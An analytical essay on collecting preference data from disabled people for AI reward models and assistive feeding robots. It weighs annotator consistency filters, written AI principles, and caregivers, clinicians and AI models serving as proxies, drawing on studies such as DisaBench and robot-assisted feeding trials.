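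One-word answers to abstract questions are weak evidence of how a chatbot should lay out a reply, and a narrow preference such as "no tables" may be much easier to teach. But the 410 comparisons that ten switch users might supply probably wouldn't shift a broad leaning. This weakens the case for recruitment as a way to change a model's values. It also weakens the sceptics' case, because the standard the model applies isn't entirely the one the designers wrote. If a disabled man asks whether to move out of his parents' house, a leaning towards freedom or family could affect which reply scores higher.

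### Answers that may not express preferences

Some annotators' answers may not represent anyone's preferences, including their own. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research into "non-attitudes", the answers people give to be cooperative when they have no real opinion. In PRISM, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, and in another 14 they thought the person had constructed a preference on the spot from whatever stood out.

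To see what inconsistency does to the combined result, they used a dataset from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, who had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. For each person and each theme, such as self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected from random sets of their ratings

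A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings of prompts on one theme vary about as much as their ratings of unrelated prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers then repeatedly drew panels of five people and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6 percent of prompts.

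The detailed counts suggest a smaller effect. Using only the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 labels (11 percent), and using only the less consistent half flipped 11 labels. The headline figure appears to add the two together. Since keeping either half flips some labels, a comparison with randomly chosen halves would help show how much consistency matters, but the paper doesn't report one.

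The ratio may also penalise careful annotators. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts with different levels of harm. An annotator who distinguishes a worried question about self-harm from a dangerous one will give more varied ratings within that theme than one who rates both 90. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering by consistency produces better reward models.

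A filter of this kind could easily remove people with unreliable devices. Suppose a woman always prefers the slow approach, but her breath tube flips a fifth of her answers. If an engineer asks her the same question twice, her recorded answers will differ 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Someone with a perfect mouse who randomly picks the slow approach 80 percent of the time will have the same record. For two-way choices, Ghafouri and colleagues count any disagreement between repeated answers as inconsistency, and the simplest remedy they describe is to exclude everyone below some consistency threshold. Fatigue could have the same effect if it makes answers late in a session less reliable.

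Their framework does have a category for device errors, "measurement artifacts", and lists fixing the instrument as one remedy. But repeating a question can show only that an answer changed, not why. In the PRISM cases, the researchers inferred the reason mostly from the content. They classed every large swing on a greeting as a non-attitude, because a greeting gives people so little to have a preference about. They would have classed a slip of the hand while scoring that greeting the same way. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, but the traits they tested didn't include disability, input device or fatigue.

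Repeating more questions would be a hard way to find out whether a person's answers disagree because of input errors or because their preferences change. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated questions per person, which is more than a third of the 41 comparisons that participants in the kitchen study managed. An engineer would learn more from calibration prompts such as "choose left." If those prompts show that 20 percent of a person's choices are flipped, then even with a settled preference, that person would give different answers to 32 percent of repeated questions. Only disagreement above that rate suggests a changeable preference. Ghafouri and colleagues also advise reviewing flagged annotators by hand before excluding them, which would help if the reviewer thought to ask about the device.

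### Written principles and AI judges

A developer who distrusts human answers can write the standard down and have an AI system apply it. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises how Anthropic first did this, in a method called Constitutional AI. The developers began with a model trained on human feedback about helpfulness. They had it criticise and rewrite its own harmful replies according to written principles, then trained a new model on the rewrites. A language model then compared pairs of replies, using one randomly chosen principle each time, and its judgments replaced human judgments about harmlessness.

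Leading developers now rely heavily on written principles, but they still use annotators. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it treats as the "final authority" on how they should behave. Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible replies. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the company still uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

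This approach has an advantage for disabled users. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a change to a principle spreads through the system quickly, whereas annotators have to learn a new policy and then label many examples. One sentence about screen readers might therefore change the system's behavior more than thousands of comparisons would, and nobody would have to click, puff or scan to make those comparisons.

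AI judges are also more consistent than a crowd, but according to the same article, they may apply only the core meaning of a principle and miss edge cases that varied human readers would raise. Given the principle "be easy to read", an AI judge might reward short sentences and ignore how a table sounds when read aloud. It may also favour freedom or love for the same reasons that reward models do, since Christian and colleagues found those leanings in the language models themselves.

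Using principles moves the question of representation from annotators to the people who write the principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Anthropic also sought feedback from outside experts, and for later versions it expects to consult people in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change to that company's equivalent document, and staff from many departments approve the final text. Neither company's description of its contributors mentions disability.

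OpenAI has changed the Model Spec in response to public comments and ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and the model's behaviour. It acknowledged that these studies didn't yet reflect broad perspectives. Written comments also favour people who write easily over those who type by scanning, although a single good comment could change a rule for everyone.

Developers do much of the checking themselves. OpenAI tested how well its models follow the Model Spec and found compliance ranging from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. Such a test can show that a model breaks a formatting rule, but it can't detect a rule that is missing from the spec.

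Other methods give outsiders a larger role. Coyne describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative outside group chooses the principles. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) presents a method that learns principles from people's stated values and their written reasons for their preferences. A reason such as "I can't follow this table by ear" can reveal a need that a choice alone would not. These methods still need people who can take part in the discussion or write down their reasons, so they don't remove the access problem.

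### When the user is the standard

The sceptical view is weakest for a robot that feeds or moves one person. Engineers can set some of its rules without asking her, such as that the food mustn't burn her mouth and the arm must stop if it meets resistance. But how full the spoon should be, and whether the robot should wait while she is talking, depend on what she wants, so experts could all agree on both and still be wrong.

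Coyne's three roles for annotators were meant for language models, but here the user fits all three. If the robot should extend somebody's judgment, it should be hers, since she is the one it touches. Her answers are the best evidence of what she likes, and she has an authority over her own body that no representative sample of the public has.

Filtering is also riskier with a single user. A language model developer who drops one inconsistent annotator still has many others, but an engineer who discards this woman's inconsistent answers has only default settings that somebody else chose. Her answers may also vary for a good reason. If swallowing gets harder as she tires, she may want a full spoon at lunch and half a spoon at dinner, and averaging the two would give her the wrong amount at both meals.

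## Whether other people or AI can answer in a disabled user's place

A caregiver who has fed the same woman every day for ten years may already know that she wants a full spoon at lunch and half a spoon at dinner. If so, an engineer could ask the caregiver, who can use a mouse and isn't tired, and it would hardly matter that the woman has to answer through a breath tube. Similarly, if screen-reader users want the same chatbot replies as everyone else, or if sighted annotators can predict what they want, leaving screen-reader users out of the annotator pool does little harm.

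A proxy is a person or AI system that answers on someone else's behalf. Even a fairly inaccurate proxy can seem good enough. Suppose a caregiver picks the option the woman would have picked 70 percent of the time. Each of the caregiver's answers carries at most 0.12 bits about the woman's preferences, less than half of what each of her own answers carries through a device that flips a fifth of them. But the caregiver can finish all 153 comparisons, for a total of up to about 18 bits, while the woman's 41 answers carry about 11.

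The caregiver's mistakes are probably not random like the tube's, although that calculation assumes they are. A caregiver who wrongly believes that the user likes the robot to hurry will choose the fast approach every time, and each extra answer will make the reward model assign a higher probability to the wrong preference. So how often a proxy is wrong matters less than whether the mistakes are all in the same direction.

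### How much control people want from a feeding robot

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) tested whether people who can't lift a fork want a robot to do as much as possible for them. Ten adults with mobility impairments ate pieces of fruit from a fork held by a robot arm. In the version where the robot had the least autonomy, the person chose the food, how the fork should pick it up, how the fork should enter the mouth and when it should approach. In other versions, the robot made one of the last three decisions.

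Participants said that making all the choices took more effort than letting the robot run the whole process, but they showed no clear preference for handing over a decision. Eight other people with mobility impairments, who watched videos of an actor using the robot, showed no clear preference either. None of the differences between autonomy levels was statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a real preference.

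Individual participants did have strong views. One wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except its speed. Another thought the autonomous mode was better for most things, but wanted the robot to ask him what to do after a mistake. Preferences also depended on who else was at the table. People eating alone rated voice control above a web page on a tablet, while people eating with their caregivers mostly rated the web page higher. When eating with others, one man found that voice commands interrupted the conversation, but another liked being able to say what he wanted and carry on talking. A proxy who knew only what someone preferred when eating alone could easily misjudge what they would want at dinner with friends.

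The study also gives some direct evidence on whether the people who struggle most to give feedback want something different. Six of the ten participants had greater limitations, including two who used sip-and-puff devices. These six rated the robot as more useful than the other four did, and gave higher scores on the questions about control, effort and daily use. An engineer who asked only the four with better movement would have underestimated the robot's value to the others. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found no sign that the two groups ranked the autonomy levels differently.

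*Learning Sequential Acquisition Policies for Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2023) describes a robot that picks up spaghetti. Three people whose impairments made it hard to eat independently rated its attempts, as did a group without mobility impairments. Both groups preferred the new method to the alternatives, but the three disabled raters scored it lower than the other group did on practicality and on whether they would use it again.

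Three people is a tiny sample, but the difference between ranking and scoring matters for reward models. A proxy who rates every behaviour one point too high will still get pairwise comparisons right, but will mislead about whether a person wants the robot at all. *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (2021) considered whether non-disabled users saw benefits for dependent people in robots that help with feeding, shoes and jackets, which is the kind of question the spaghetti raters disagreed on.

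An observer who judges by efficiency can also misjudge what a user values. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues had six people with motor impairments, one of whom had helped design the robot, eat a meal with it outside the lab. A typical bite took between one minute and almost two and a half, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Someone judging by speed would probably have chosen a caregiver over the robot, but users rated the robot higher for letting them choose their next bite, get it when they wanted it and feel independent.

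The quadriplegic man who had helped with the design then used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. He called it "weirdly empowering" to feed himself, even if it took three times as long. His caregivers worried that the robot couldn't pick up enough of the foods he liked. They were right, and he agreed he wouldn't use it for every meal. But he thought it did well with pizza and enjoyed using it at dinner, when he wasn't in a hurry.

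Caregivers also have a stake in the answer. The man expected his caregivers to offer to feed him themselves if the robot took too long to set up, and he thought that would be reasonable. A caregiver's judgment of the robot may therefore reflect both what he wants and what makes the caregiver's work easier. Both matter, but a reward model trained on the caregiver's answers as if they were his preferences couldn't separate them.

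He didn't fully predict his own preferences either. Before the trial, two of his five goals were to eat breakfast and a snack while working. He found that the robot needed too much of his attention for him to do both, and by the end he had decided that eating was worth that attention. A proxy who repeated his original goals would have been out of date within a week.

### What caregivers and clinicians get wrong

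Health researchers have compared patients' own answers with other people's guesses for decades, mostly about quality of life. In *The Disability Paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people. The paradox is that 54.3 percent of those with moderate to serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outside observers would have thought their daily lives undesirable.

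Other people's guesses can differ greatly from disabled people's own answers. Gerhart, Koziol-McLain and colleagues (1994), in *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury*, asked 233 emergency care workers to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18 percent thought they would be glad to be alive, while 92 percent of people who had such injuries said they were.

Even people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but can usually move only their eyes, often say they are happy. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey on Self-Assessed Well-Being in a Cohort of Chronic Locked-In Syndrome Patients*, invited 168 members of a French patients' association to take part. Of the 65 whose answers they could analyse, 47 (72 percent) described themselves as happy and 18 as unhappy. But 77 of those invited never replied, and miserable people may be less willing to spend hours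 spelling out answers with their eyes, so the true share of happy people could be much lower.

These ratings may also reflect adaptation. After an injury, a person might use "good" to mean "good, considering my injury", so the same word describes a worse life. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) tried to avoid this problem in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*. They gave 49 kidney dialysis patients and 49 healthy people handheld computers that asked about their mood at random moments over a week. Asking about mood in the moment leaves less room for people to compare their lives with what they expected. The study found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although healthy people had expected them to be.

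A person could also adapt by giving up on things they can't have. A woman who has waited for help all her life might say she doesn't mind a slow robot, but mind a great deal after using a fast one for a month. That is a good reason to let her try both, but it doesn't make a clinician's guess more accurate, since the clinician hasn't lived with either robot.

Quality of life is also a much broader question than how close a robot should stop. The closest evidence on narrower choices comes from medical treatment. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which relatives and other surrogates predicted which treatments a patient would want in hypothetical situations. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the predictions were right 68 percent of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than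 those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

The treatment decisions were mostly about serious illness, and families rarely get to practise predicting those. A caregiver sees hundreds of meals and gets an immediate reaction to each spoonful, so predictions about feeding should be better. Sprangers and Aaronson's 1992 review of proxy ratings in chronic disease supports this. They found that proxies did better on concrete, observable matters and tended to underestimate patients' overall quality of life. A caregiver who can see that a spoonful was too big to swallow may still miss that being fed at someone else's pace is humiliating.

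### Judging what a chatbot writes

Some replies are obviously harmful once someone points out the problem. For example, if asked how a blind person can fry an egg, a chatbot might suggest touching the hot pan. Disabled people themselves disagree about other replies.

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) collected 525 replies from three language models to questions involving disability. Four annotators with experience of disability, covering mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision, worked on the dataset. Two of them judged each reply harmful or safe, and they disagreed on 143 replies (27.2 percent).

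Agreement on the other 73 percent sounds high, but most replies were harmless. Two people who marked replies at random, while calling the same overall share harmful, would have agreed about 61 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. It averaged 0.31 between annotators and varied with the kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Agreement between disabled annotators |
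|---|---|
| Physical harm, stereotyping | Highest of the twelve categories |
| Erasure (ignoring a disability when it matters) | 0.18 |
| Pity or glorification | 0.09 |

Kim and colleagues argue that the low figures show real disputes within the disability community, since the same guidelines produced good agreement on physical harm. That is plausible, but the guidelines could also have been clearer about physical harm than about pity. The pity figure also comes from only 33 replies.

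The annotators also rated the prompts from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. As with the feeding robots, people agreed much more on the order than on how high the ratings should be. Kim and colleagues report that each annotator gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own disability, which is hard to reconcile with such similar rankings.

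A fifth rater, who was an expert in red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) but had no lived experience of disability, settled the 143 disputes and judged 57 of the replies, or 40 percent, harmful. One of the two original annotators had called each disputed reply harmful, so their combined rate on the same replies was 50 percent. The ten-point difference is larger than chance would usually produce, and Kim and colleagues say that the fifth rater missed subtle harms in particular. But results from one person can't show whether the difference came from a lack of experience or ordinary leniency, especially when the disabled annotators differed so much in strictness. Kim and colleagues were also among the annotators, so they were partly testing how well other people applied categories they had helped to write.

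An AI judge did better in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), a study of wording that treats disabled people as lesser. The researchers first asked 110 disabled people to mark up short stories about characters with disabilities like theirs. Agreement was weak to moderate, with kappa from 0.18 for stories about reduced mobility to 0.40 for those about intellectual and learning disabilities. A third of participants found it ableist that a blind character in one story felt a sense of accomplishment as her coffee brewed.

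The researchers combined these responses into one "human" annotation per story and had GPT-4o write a competing one. Just over 100 other disabled people then reviewed both, believing that both came from AI.

| | Human annotation | AI annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with its judgments | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| Share of participants who preferred it overall | 23.4% | 43.9% |

The remaining 32.7 percent had no preference. Participants liked the AI version for its plain language and consistency, and found the human version more moving and better informed about disability culture. The human version was slightly better at finding ableist phrases in six of the seven groups of stories, and the AI version was better at correcting them in six of the seven.

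The human version was at a disadvantage because it merged the views of many people who disagreed. GPT-4o also drafted the human version's explanations and corrections, which the researchers then edited against the original responses. Participants complained that this version was wordy and that its corrections didn't always match its explanations, which might happen with any text assembled this way. The preference for the AI therefore came partly from its text having a single author.

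The equal agreement scores are also weaker evidence for a proxy than they look. Participants rated only the sentences that an annotator had flagged, so the scores don't reflect anything the annotator missed. They also read the annotator's explanation before saying whether they agreed. One autistic participant didn't think the story was ableist until the AI's notes persuaded them that some of it was. A proxy has to predict what a person would have said unprompted, and a persuasive AI could score well here without being able to do that.

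### Labelling other people's speech and pictures

Annotators who don't share a speaker's disability can agree with one another and still be wrong. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* examines Sep-28k, a large collection of three-second podcast clips of people who stutter. Three annotators, who apparently didn't stutter, had labelled each clip for five kinds of disfluency. Researchers who do stutter later checked 2,621 of the clips, giving priority to those on which the original annotators had agreed unanimously, and changed the labels on more than a quarter.

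Most of the original annotators' mistakes were false positives. Across the five kinds of disfluency, they marked 939 instances that the later researchers didn't accept and missed 352. For example, they sometimes labelled a long "um" as a stutter when the speaker was only thinking. Chhan and colleagues' method of weighting crowd votes by agreement would make this kind of shared error worse.

People who stutter weren't perfect proxies for each other either. Two of them listened repeatedly to the same recording, and one heard a block (a moment when the speaker can't get a sound out) where the other heard only repeated sounds. The researchers then showed four speakers annotations of their own speech, and two pointed out small disfluencies that both annotators had missed. Another agreed that a passage labelled as repetition sounded like it, but she knew it was a block because that is how her blocks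 come out. So someone with the same disability can hear things that an outsider misses, but still can't hear everything the speaker knows about their own speech.

Describing pictures for blind people is a different case, because the proxy has information that the user lacks. A sighted person can check whether a description matches the picture, but may not know which details a blind reader wants. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* discusses VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people, with questions about the photographs. The sighted crowdworkers who labelled it were often unsure which visual information would be most useful. They disagreed with in-house experts more than 40 percent of the time about whether a photograph had a privacy or quality problem. This disagreement shows that the labels were unreliable, but it doesn't measure how sighted and blind people's judgments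 differ, since the experts may also have been sighted.

*Sightation Counts* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) divides the work more sensibly. Sighted people assessed AI-written descriptions of diagrams instead of writing their own. Teachers of visually impaired students, who were themselves blind or had low vision, then evaluated the results and found the sighted assessments useful. A sighted assessor can catch an arrow described backwards, and a blind teacher can tell whether the description makes sense to someone who has never seen the diagram.

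Training can make outsiders better at this work. In *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 103 people to rate AI-generated pictures of disabled people for use in a presentation. Some then read a one-page guide to common stereotypes, such as sad people in hospitals or superheroes with bionic limbs. The guide made people less likely to choose stereotyped pictures, but automatic feedback from an AI system did not clearly do the same.

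But some participants would still use a stereotype if it made the person "look" disabled, because they wanted their audience to recognise the disability at a glance. A disabled person may not want that from the picture. Even if a guide teaches a proxy what to look for, the proxy may have different aims.

### AI systems playing a disabled person

A developer who can't find enough disabled annotators might ask a language model to pretend to be one. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, had three models write social media posts as people with disabilities, including autism, blindness and depression, and compared them with 1,250 Reddit posts by disabled people. Software that scores the emotional tone of words rated between 96 and 99.7 percent of each model's posts as positive, but rated 53 percent of the Reddit posts as negative.

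The real posts were more often about pain, doctors, jobs and money. The models wrote about journeys, community and inclusion, and tended to present hardship as personal growth. Another program that checked the posts for signs of depression found none in GPT-4o-mini's, even when the model was supposed to be writing as a depressed person.

The gap comes partly from how the comparison was made. Reddit posts aren't a representative sample of disabled people's lives, since people often post there because something has gone wrong, and about a sixth of these posts came from a forum about depression. The models were told to introduce themselves, which usually calls for some cheerfulness, and they were almost as positive when playing a person with no stated disability. All three models are now old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

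The models wrote more about careers, food and adventure when they played a person with no stated disability than when they played a disabled person. A reward model trained on the choices of a model playing a disabled user might learn to favor encouragement when a blind user asks for a restaurant recommendation.

AI proxies can also be too negative. Bombieri and colleagues describe an earlier study in which language models filled in questionnaires as disabled people and reported less education, lower incomes and lower life satisfaction. Some of those differences are real, so the answers aren't necessarily wrong. But the same kind of system can write posts that are too positive and questionnaire answers that are too negative, so a developer can't correct it by making every answer a bit more negative.

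Telling an AI system more about a person's disability may make it worse at answering in that person's place. Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, had 15 models describe pictures of people, with and without being told that the person might have a particular disability. One picture showed someone working at a desk in a tidy office. When the prompt mentioned a possible mental health condition, the description of the same picture changed to someone "seemingly withdrawn and tense".

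The share of descriptions with unsupported guesses of this kind ranged from 2.7 percent for GPT-4o to 94.3 percent for Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. GPT-4o's figure was low partly because the model fully or partially declined to describe the person in 42 percent of cases. Another AI model judged the descriptions, and Panda and colleagues checked its judgments against those of annotators with lived experience of disability.

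The models were prompted to describe each person "considering they may have" a condition, which practically invites speculation. But an engineer who gives an AI proxy a user's diagnosis and asks what that user wants also invites it. The therapists in the kitchen study wanted the system to rely more on diagnoses.

A better approach would be to give the model some of the woman's own answers and test whether it can predict the rest. If it does no better than a model given only her diagnosis, it hasn't learned anything specific to her.

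### Choosing a proxy for each kind of question

How well a proxy does depends heavily on what someone asks it.

| Question | Most promising proxy | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Could this reply injure someone? | A trained rater who knows how the person does the task | Missing a danger that only some users face |
| Does this description match the picture? | A sighted person | Describing the wrong details |
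| Is this spoonful too big? | A regular caregiver | Missing changes with fatigue or company |
| Was that sound a stutter? | Another person who stutters | Missing what only the speaker can feel |
| Is this wording ableist? | Several disabled people, perhaps with AI help | Treating one view as everyone's |
| Is this robot worth using? | None of those tested | Judging by speed, or by the proxy's own convenience |

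On contested questions, even a proxy who always knew the majority view among disabled people would often be wrong about a particular person. The *DisaBench* annotators agreed on about 73 percent of replies, which is the rate one would expect if, for every reply, 84 percent of disabled people held one view and 16 percent held the other (0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73). The proxy would then match any particular person 84 percent of the time. If the disagreement is concentrated in some of the replies, which seems likely given the figures for pity, the best possible match rate is lower, though never below 73 percent.

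A developer can do better by asking several disabled people and recording how many give each answer. That works for a chatbot with many users, some of whom can choose a different style. It helps much less with a robot that serves one woman, because she may dislike a slow approach even if 60 percent of people with her injury like it.

A disabled user can check her proxy against a few of her own answers. Suppose she and her caregiver answer the same 41 comparisons, and her device records the wrong choice for a fifth of her answers. A caregiver who predicts her choices 90 percent of the time will match 74 percent of her recorded answers, and one who predicts them 60 percent of the time will match 56 percent. With 41 comparisons, chance would typically move these figures by seven or eight points, so an engineer could usually tell the two caregivers apart. With only ten, it would move them by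 about 15 points, nearly as much as the 18-point difference between the caregivers.

The engineer also needs to check which questions the caregiver and the woman answer differently. An overall score of 80 percent would not show, for example, that the caregiver was right about every spoonful but wrong about every approach speed. If the engineer finds that pattern, the caregiver can answer the questions about food, and the woman can save her effort for the ones about speed.

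She may still want someone to answer for her, for instance on days when she is too tired to use the tube. In Coyne's terms, the person she appoints has some authority as well as evidence. That is true even if this person, like the surrogates in the medical studies, predicts her wishes no better than anyone else would. The robot should still give her an easy way to overrule the person she appoints.
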